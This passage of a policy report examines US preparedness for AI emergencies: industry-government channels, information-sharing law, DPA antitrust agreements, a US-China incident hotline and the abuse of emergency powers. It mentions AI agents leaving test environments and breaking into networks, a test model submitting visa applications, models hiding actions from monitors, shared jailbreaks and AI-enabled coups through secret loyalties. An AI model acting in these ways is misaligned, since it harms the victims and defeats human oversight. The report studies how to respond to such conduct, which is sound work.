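They also have to agree on what they will share. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that each side holds information the other lacks. Agencies have intelligence and long experience defending secure facilities, while companies see how attackers use their models. In an incident, officials would also want logs and a list of where the model runs, which a company would normally guard closely.

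Companies will share more if the law protects them. Their lawyers will ask whether a report could become evidence in a lawsuit or reach a competitor through a public-records request, and whether a call that includes two rivals could look like collusion.

Some of what the government knows is classified, so a company needs a few staff with security clearances, including an engineer who could act on the information. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year. Only American citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the AI experts working in the country.

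Someone also has to lead, and it is better to decide who before a crisis than during one. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a lead agency for each kind of danger, with an interim lead for dangers that fit no category. The president and the National Security Council would take over if hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk. CSET proposed that the Department of Homeland Security lead the preparations, because an AI emergency may spread across several sectors and the department already coordinates the agencies responsible for them.

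### The existing channels

Since 2024, federal agencies and AI companies have set up or announced at least seven arrangements that could serve as channels between them. Companies take part in all of them voluntarily.

| Channel | Who takes part | What companies must do | Known use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, January 2025 | CISA, other agencies, AI developers and users | Nothing | None published |
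| CAISI's testing agreements, from August 2024 | CAISI, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the first companies | Give CAISI access to models on agreed terms | Anthropic says CAISI's researchers assessed Fable 5's safeguards |
| Information-sharing center for AI, planned in July 2025 | Homeland Security would lead | Nothing yet | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member companies only | Nothing towards the government | Not public |
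| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon and volunteers from industry | Nothing | It handles software flaws |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight, without legal force | None |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting system, in preparation | A White House task force and the AI companies | Not settled | The task force has examined one case |

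CISA's playbook lists what a company might report about an attack involving AI and explains how the agency would pass the information on. It is better suited to a victim like Hugging Face than to a company whose own agent has attacked someone, because that company has much more to lose by reporting.

Through the testing agreements, officials can draw on government staff who already know the models, which no checklist can provide. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to new models before and after release. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a wider voluntary system in which companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. But testers can only advise, and the decision to restrict Fable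 5 lay with the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

The planned center would follow a model common in other industries, where an information sharing and analysis center collects threat reports from its members and warns the rest. The administration's AI Action Plan put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of it. Companies already do some of this among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. CSET suggests that the forum could also serve as a point of contact for national security agencies.

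Amazon and Microsoft belong to the forum but are not among the accord's six signatories. Both run large cloud services, and officials would need their help to stop a model running on rented computers.

### Gold Eagle and the White House accord

Gold Eagle is the most developed of the newer channels. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it takes in reports of software flaws that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates, and passes them to the companies that can issue a patch. It coordinates fixes but cannot order them. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*,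 called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be valuable in an AI-aided cyberattack but of little use if people lost control of an AI system.

The accord of 29 September is about how companies supervise themselves. It is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that such commitments can shape what courts and regulators later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones requires companies to report incidents to the government.

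President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they had no new rule to back the warning.

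Michael's department may be the wrong recipient for early news of a breach, since Anthropic has reason to hesitate after its dispute with the Pentagon. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, as a partner to Clayton's. A company that discovers its agent has broken into a bank could now reasonably call Clayton's staff, Michael's, CISA, CAISI or the Justice Department, so publishing a single phone number would be more useful than creating another task force.

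AI companies have recently shown that they will share some security findings with the government early. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, and the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had shared its research with the government.

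The disclosures warned defenders before any known attack, although it is unclear which channel the companies used. They were also an easy case, because the companies were reporting a discovery rather than admitting a mistake. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a mistake to admit and took at least ten days to tell the Australian government.

### The law that protects sharing

Most of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which has the same abbreviation as the agency CISA. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the Act's main protections. Companies that share information about cyber threats get an exemption from antitrust law and keep their attorney-client privilege, the government must treat their commercial information as confidential, and the Act overrides conflicting state laws.

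Congress has let the Act lapse twice, from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). In February Congress revived it retroactively and extended it to 30 September, and a stopgap law later extended it to 11 December. As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but unless Congress acts it will expire within days, on the same date as most of the DPA.

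The House has voted to extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a law firm's review dated 17 November, called the defence bill's future uncertain. Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, has blocked separate attempts to renew the Act for a long period.

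A lapse of the Act may do less damage than industry groups fear. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the 2025 gap seemed to have a limited effect on sharing. But that gap lasted only six weeks, and companies could expect Congress to restore the Act. Gold Eagle is more exposed, since industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the administration has made clear that the programme depends on the Act.

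The Act also covers only information about cyber threats and defences. A company could pass on a jailbreak technique or the address of a server that an escaped agent is using, but a test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen would probably fall outside the Act. Rival laboratories can use the Act to warn each other about cyber threats, but they cannot safely agree to slow down together, because it does not let competitors exchange their future competitive plans, which would include training schedules and release dates.

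### Section 708: letting competitors act together

Section 708 of the DPA is designed for agreements of that kind. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act together under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Unlike most of the Act, it never expires. The process, which a legal primer at Mondaq describes, has these steps:

1. The president, or an official he delegates, finds that some condition may threaten national defense and consults the industry. Companies can lobby for this but cannot start the process themselves.
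2. The sponsoring agency publishes notice of its meetings, at least seven days ahead, and drafts the agreement with the companies. The meetings are open to the public unless national defense or confidentiality requires otherwise.
3. The attorney general consults the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He must then find that the agreement is necessary for a national-defense objective and that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve it.
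4. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement, which cannot take effect without the attorney general's finding.
5. The participants adopt plans of action, which set out who will do what under the agreement. Each plan needs the same finding.
6. The attorney general reports on the agreement to Congress and the president every year.

The defence covers only conduct that follows the agreement and does not deliberately violate antitrust law. No court has published a decision on the defence's limits. There is also no report of an attorney general rejecting a proposed agreement, perhaps because the agencies settle their differences while drafting.

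The second Trump administration has used section 708 twice. On 11 June 2026, the day before the Anthropic order, Trump found that "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" may threaten national defense. He let the defense secretary arrange agreements for weapons makers to share information about their suppliers and plan together for shortages. The Department of Energy has set up an agreement that lets nuclear-fuel companies coordinate new capacity from mining to recycling. Both uses are meant to increase production.

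The process is too slow to begin in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump delegated the power in March 2020, but the agreement on distributing medical supplies did not take effect until August. An AI agreement would need to be approved, with plans of action ready to use, before a crisis.

### A joint patch and a joint pause

Suppose researchers find a jailbreak that works on five developers' models. The 2015 Act would let the company that learns of it tell the other four. The developers might want to release their fixes on the same day, because an early fix could show attackers how the jailbreak works. They might also want to switch off the affected feature until then, but competitors who agree to withhold a service risk antitrust liability.

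A plan of action under section 708 could remove most of that risk. It might require each company to notify the others and the sponsoring agency within 24 hours, use a common test to decide whether a fix works, and limit any joint suspension to ten days. The attorney general could easily justify the finding, because a fix by one company would leave the jailbreak usable on four other models.

A joint pause would be harder to approve. Suppose all five companies find that their newest systems hide actions from monitors, and none will stop training alone for fear that a rival will get ahead. That fear is the reason to allow an agreement, but to show each other that they had stopped, the companies would have to share details of their computing use that antitrust lawyers would normally tell them to keep secret.

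The attorney general would have to consider milder alternatives to an exemption. Officials could ask each company separately to hold back, as they did with OpenAI and GPT-5.6 in June. If separate requests worked, an exemption would be unnecessary. Such requests would probably work for a few days but less well over months, when each company would have to trust that its rivals had received and obeyed the same request.

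A critic could also object, as with a shutdown order under Title I, that Congress wrote the DPA to increase production. One reply is that protecting the power grid counts as national defense. That seems reasonable for a short pause tied to a specific defect, but it is a much weaker argument for a pause with no end date, which would look like five large companies agreeing not to compete.

Even an approved pause would bind only the companies that chose to join. A developer outside the agreement, or in China, could keep training. The plan should therefore let participants leave if an outsider overtakes them, although that would make the pause less dependable.

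### Early warning of dangerous abilities

In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists asked Congress for $8 million a year to run the proposed coordinating office, or between $8,000 and $80,000 per expected report. Each report would describe the tests a company had run, its safeguards and the computing power used for the model. Working groups of agencies, companies and civil society would then prepare responses to particular dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

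Gold Eagle already does something similar for software flaws, and Michael's system may do it for breaches and jailbreaks. Neither seems designed for a company that finds its model can help make a pathogen. That case requires different defenders, such as vaccine researchers and the firms that sell synthetic DNA.

The memo's choice of the Bureau of Industry and Security as coordinator looks worse after June 2026, because that bureau issued the order against Anthropic. A company will be slower to report a dangerous ability to an office that can take its product off the market the same day. The memo noted that companies might worry less about reporting to a body that is not a regulator. Congress could give the coordinating role to CAISI and require it to pass only serious cases to officials with enforcement powers.

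### Bringing in experts during a crisis

A warning is of little use if nobody in government can understand it. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues concluded in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) that the government has too few AI security specialists for a national crisis and no way to bring in outsiders quickly. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an expert the government began hiring on its first day would have started work at least two months after it ended.

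The existing ways to bring outside experts into government also have limits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. Agencies may appoint private-sector consultants, but those consultants cannot do work that regular employees already do. Many candidates own shares in AI companies, which could create conflicts of interest, and few would sell them for a job lasting several weeks.

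The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Experts would get their clearances in advance, train together, and leave their ordinary jobs when called, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. O'Brien and colleagues think it may be the only one of their six recommendations that could meet the need alone. Cheaper steps include listing the specialists agencies already have and signing contracts that keep outside experts on call.

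Calling up engineers from AI companies would still be difficult, because a company in the middle of an incident needs its best engineers itself, and other companies may want theirs to check their own systems. A reserve should therefore draw heavily on universities, national laboratories and independent testers. The BRIDGE AI Act, a House Republican bill, would let CISA try a small reserve, recruiting from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

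### The worry about capture

Critics of close channels fear capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. Officials who talk to the same few companies every week may adopt the companies' view of which risks matter. Reservists might return to employers whose models they had just investigated. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client.

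A channel can also let one company use the government against another. Amazon, for example, whose warning led to the June order, invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Nobody has shown that Amazon intended to use the government this way, but officials who hear from one company in private can't easily tell a sincere warning from a commercially motivated one.

The best reply to concerns about dependence on companies is that officials without a channel depend on them even more, as the players in the European exercises did. Government testers with regular access to models can dispute a company's claims, and a reservist who has worked at a rival laboratory may recognise a bad excuse.

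That reply works for testing and emergency contacts, but it doesn't justify keeping the arrangements secret. Section 708 is a useful model for limiting the danger because it involves antitrust officials, normally requires publication, and leads to an annual report to Congress. The other channels could at least publish their membership and how often they are used. CSET also recommends giving more outside researchers access to models and setting up a secure line for whistleblowers, so officials would hear from people the companies did not choose.

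Conflict-of-interest rules create the sharpest tension between hiring experts quickly and keeping them independent. O'Brien and colleagues count the rules as a barrier to surge hiring but accept that they serve a vital purpose. A sensible compromise would let reservists keep their shares but bar them from cases involving their employer or its direct competitors. For an expert from one of the largest laboratories, that might exclude most of the cases in which the government would want help.

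## Contact between governments during an AI emergency

A company may report an incident to its own government within the hour even though the damage is in another country. In the Medicare case, for example, the agent belonged to an American company and the files belonged to Australia.

Australia and the United States are allies, but the same intrusion into a Chinese power company would be far more dangerous, because Chinese officials would see an attack coming from computers rented in America and might have only minutes to decide what was behind it. It could be a criminal, an American intelligence agency, or an AI agent that had left its test environment without anyone directing it. The logs might look much the same in each case, but the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises found that the right responses conflict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports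 that the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

### The channel announced in September 2026

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He did not include chip export controls in the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

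ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

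An official could use the difference in names to avoid reporting something, since an ordinary reader would take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems. The larger gap is that neither statement defines an incident. A Chinese commentary republished in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says the two sides were short of time in September and left the specifics for November. It lists what they had to settle, including which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

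The United States and China have shown little public sign of settling any of this. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as saying on 10 November that the countries "are establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

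Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement includes this. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did, and neither side seems to have announced results. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

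The dialogue is still part of the trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, which gives it senior attention but exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A channel that depends on trade negotiators staying on good terms might stop working when the two governments most need it. The September summit also produced a promise of faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and those lines would be a useful backup.

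### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. It connected teleprinters, because leaders speaking by telephone might misunderstand each other or answer too hastily. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the messages. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis.

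The line proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think America was joining the war. An AI emergency could call for a similar explanation before a government cuts network links or probes foreign servers in pursuit of an escaped model.

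The hotline had faults too. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon when the first Soviet message of that war came in, and staff had to extend it to the White House. Accidents also cut the cable several times in the 1960s, and the two countries agreed in 1971 to add satellite links. A line for AI incidents needs a separate route even more, because rogue agents might have compromised the ordinary networks.

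The 1963 agreement did not specify what either side had to report. A second agreement, signed in 1971, partly filled this gap. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is valuable because it obliges a government to report an incident it does not yet understand.

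### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident meets three main conditions. It must involve a nuclear facility or activity that the convention covers. It must have released radioactive material, or be likely to. And there must be an actual or possible release across a border that could affect radiological safety in another state. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and then send them the details it has. Each country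 must keep a contact point that is available at all times.

This is a good trigger for an emergency because it requires neither proof of harm nor an admission of fault. A government can report an "assumed" cause and correct it later. The trigger's weakness is that the country responsible for the accident judges whether the release is significant, and nobody can punish it for staying silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Experts traced it to the region around the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its facilities was responsible, and no state notified the IAEA of an accident.

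Still, neighbouring countries could tell from ruthenium in the air over Europe that something had happened and roughly where. A large radioactive release is therefore hard to hide, which gives governments a reason to report it first. An AI intrusion leaves traces in the victim's logs, but these may point to a rented server in a third country, so a government that keeps quiet is more likely to escape notice.

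### What an AI notice would contain

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for contact. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into Medicare's files would fit Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's.

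Both tests could be useful at different levels. An incident that met Triolo's test would prompt a message between technical staff, and one that met Chan's would bring in senior officials at once. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds a third level for incidents affecting nuclear command systems, which should quickly reach both leaders. Most messages would be between technical staff, which would also keep them in practice.

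The next table adapts the convention's list of required information, using an invented example in which an American company's agent has entered a hospital network in China.

| The 1986 convention asks for | An AI notice would give | Example of a first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the system began acting without authority, and on what | 02:10 UTC; an agent left a test and entered a hospital billing network |
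| The facility involved | The developer, the computers in use and any known copies | One developer, two data centres; search for copies continues |
| Assumed or established cause | Whether a person is directing the system, and how sure the sender is | Probably nobody; staff have checked half of the logs |
| Character of the release | Server addresses, stolen passwords and methods of entry | 14 addresses and one supplier's password |
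| Weather and expected spread | Systems the agent could reach next | 30 other hospitals that use the same supplier |
| Protective measures | What the sender has done and plans to do | Developer stopped the model at 03:00 |
| Updates | Time of the next message | 05:00, or earlier if staff find a copy |
| No equivalent | What the sender wants the recipient to do | Cancel the password and keep the logs |

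The server addresses and passwords are the most urgent items, because the hospital can act on them even if its government doesn't believe anything else in the notice. A first notice should go out even if some information is still missing.

However, a government can send a notice only if it knows that a system from its own country is involved, and for a week after the Hugging Face attack even OpenAI did not know its agents were involved. The channel therefore also needs a standard way for the victim's government to send the times and addresses it has recorded and ask whether the other side recognises them. Even a negative answer would help if it listed the companies that had checked.

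When one government asks another about an AI incident, someone has to collect the answer. 李 and 赫德林 argue in the opinion article *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* that the US-China channel lacks inputs because no American federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Triolo likewise thinks both countries first need domestic reporting systems. Notices do depend on such systems, but officials could pass questions on to the largest developers without waiting for a law. China has similar work to do, since its guide on AI emergencies isn't binding either.

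### Proposals for wider protocols

A channel between two governments would not have helped Australia, and the scientists who called for emergency preparedness in September 2024 had a broader arrangement in mind. They met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Western signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

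Under one proposed set of agreements, an international body would convene national AI safety authorities, which would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. Tripwires would be warning signs, agreed in advance, that a model had become too dangerous to continue with as before. The proposal is more ambitious than a hotline because it covers what a country does at home before anything crosses a border.

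Barnett and Scher (2025) go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calling for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide if governments decide to. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects the present course of AI development to end in catastrophe. But the infrastructure would be useful even to people who doubt that, for example against terrorism. Their open questions include how to design an AI emergency response plan, and how far and how soon a halt must become international. Governments would struggle to coordinate a halt if they had never exchanged routine warnings through a notification channel.

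The smaller step is politically easier. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. A modest version of the wider idea would copy the IAEA's role as a relay. A small office could forward notices to every state that might be affected. It would have no authority over the companies or the models, and existing national AI safety institutes might staff it.

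### Secrets, deception and silence

A notice can reveal what a country's AI can do. If an unreleased American model had broken into a well-defended Chinese network, Beijing would learn from the notice that such a model existed and which weakness it had used. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Governments can limit what they reveal, because a notice needs to cover only the effects and means of defence, not the model's design and training. The 1986 convention also lets a state supply information in confidence. Governments may also fear that a notice will count as a confession, so they could borrow a principle from the EU's voluntary code, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

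These protections work well when the victim has already noticed the intrusion, because staying silent would then conceal little. They are weakest when the victim hasn't noticed, because a government that learns its AI agent is undetected in a rival's network would give up an intelligence advantage by reporting it. Its best reason to report is that the intrusion would look like an attack if the rival discovered it later, but that may not be enough to persuade it.

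Deception is a more serious problem, because an attacker could call its operation an accident to delay retaliation. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 70% chance that an intrusion is accidental. Suppose also that an honest government would send an accident notice 90% of the time, and a dishonest one 50% of the time. After receiving the notice, they should raise the estimate only to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 81\%$$

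The numbers are invented, but they show how weak a bare assurance is as evidence. A notice is more convincing if it includes passwords and addresses that let the victim shut the agent out completely, because an attacker would rarely give those away. If an attacker did so only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives about 98%. An attacker could still sacrifice one group of agents to protect another, so the recipient should keep looking for others.

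The verbal understanding about military AI is weaker evidence. If both countries kept humans in charge of major operations, an attack by an autonomous agent would more likely be an accident, but neither can verify that the other does.

A notice may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. A political leader may refuse a call to show displeasure, but a line between technical staff gives less opportunity for that. Hourly tests, like those on the Moscow line, would at least show whether the line was staffed. The warning is useful even if the other government doesn't reply, because the hospital can still cancel a stolen password. The sender should state what it will do next and when, so that silence doesn't delay containment.

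## Do dormant powers get abused, and what limits them?

A standby power lets officials give binding orders at home, unlike a warning to a foreign government, which commits nobody to anything, and they may do so when there is no emergency. Misuse here means activating a power when its trigger has not occurred, or using it for a purpose the legislature would have rejected. Critics of dormant powers can point to a long American record, although it is less damning than it looks from the raw numbers.

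### Emergencies that never end

In 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency, according to Little on History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended them, but new ones have accumulated since, despite the act's yearly expiry rule. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list from the Brennan Center at New York University, gives 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 2026. Its notes show at least 47 still in force, including 24 that are more than ten years old, the oldest of which dates from the Iran hostage crisis.

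Presidents now declare emergencies faster. Joe Biden declared 11 in four years, and Donald Trump declared 11 in little more than a year after returning to office. Trump's August 2026 order on grid equipment added another.

Congress has rarely intervened. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, 2025). Of the 91 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, Congress has ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. The renewal requirement is hardly a check either. An emergency over Iranian oil lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president then renewed it as if it had never lapsed.

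Presidents have also declared emergencies to fill gaps in ordinary law. They declared six between 1983 and 2001 to keep export controls running when Congress let the export statute expire. The last of the six was still in force in June 2026, eight years after Congress passed a new export law.

An emergency's age alone doesn't prove abuse. Of the 24 oldest emergencies in force, 22 rely on IEEPA, mostly for sanctions on foreign governments and armed groups, and Congress has shown little wish to end them. A better criticism is that a power spreads to new uses while it stays in force. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency over the 2001 attacks for the 25th year in a row. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, who wrote that nobody decided to make the accompanying sanctions powers permanent and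 that "not one of those authorities was written with Venezuela in mind".

The Brennan Center counts 137 statutory powers that a president may be able to use after declaring a national emergency, and 13 more that become available if Congress declares one. Many are sensible and some are trivial, such as waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea. Others, including powers to take over domestic communications or seize Americans' bank accounts, seem to the Center like "the stuff of authoritarian regimes". Presidents can also revive forgotten laws. In 1973, Richard Nixon threatened to use a Civil War-era law to pay for military operations in Cambodia if Congress refused him the money, which prompted Congress to start searching existing law for emergency powers.

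A narrow power over AI models would therefore join many broader ones that already exist. The added danger would depend partly on whether it replaced any of them.

### Evidence from other countries

According to *State of Emergency*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, nine in ten constitutions contain emergency clauses, and half of the governments with such clauses used them during the pandemic. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare one over political turmoil when the economy is also in crisis. This could be because leaders use emergencies to protect themselves in hard times, or because economic crises cause real unrest.

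*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) compared 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist incidents and less likely to do so in an election year, supposedly because they think voters dislike emergencies. Government repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, which gives no sign that the extra repression made anyone safer. This doesn't show that emergencies cause attacks, because governments would keep emergencies in place where they expect more attacks.

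Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, found that, allowing for severity, natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. That would explain why governments gain power better than it explains the additional deaths. They also found that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the worse the effect on basic human rights.

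Stricter rules for declaring an emergency may be broken more often. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and identified 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did, and declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Perhaps governments that expect a refusal declare an emergency without seeking approval.

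All of these findings are correlations, and they concern whole states of emergency, which can restrict movement, assembly and the press. An order to suspend one AI model is much narrower, so the findings on repression may not apply to it, though the findings on how governments treat the rules probably do. Governments are more likely to abuse emergency powers when the rules for invoking them are easy to meet, and more likely to evade the rules when they are hard to meet, so a legislature has to expect some of both.

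### When nobody is left to refuse

Advanced AI could remove an informal limit on misuse, the people who refuse to carry out an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describe three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy:

- leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them;
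- the heads of an AI project build in secret loyalties, for example in military robots that pass their security tests;
- senior people in a company or government get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

The paper analyses a possible threat from AI more broadly capable than people, so it cannot show how likely such a coup is.

Emergency powers matter most in the third case. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to share access to frontier systems, and governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. An official with the power to suspend or commandeer models could undo both safeguards.

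Outsiders might not notice abuse in time. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police how governments use their models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep the data, and that legislatures often lack access and capacity.

The plotter may also be someone who runs an AI company, so somebody outside the company has to be able to stop its system. A legislature therefore has to guard against plotters in both government and AI companies, which is a good reason not to let one person decide whether to stop a system.

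### The case for holding the powers

The best-known modern defence of executive discretion comes from law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argued that governments in an emergency have to trade liberty against security, and that the executive is best placed to do it because it has the information, can keep secrets and can move quickly. Judges and legislators lack these advantages, so they should largely defer. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they added that laws like the National Emergencies Act restrain presidents very little, and that the main restraints are elections and public opinion.

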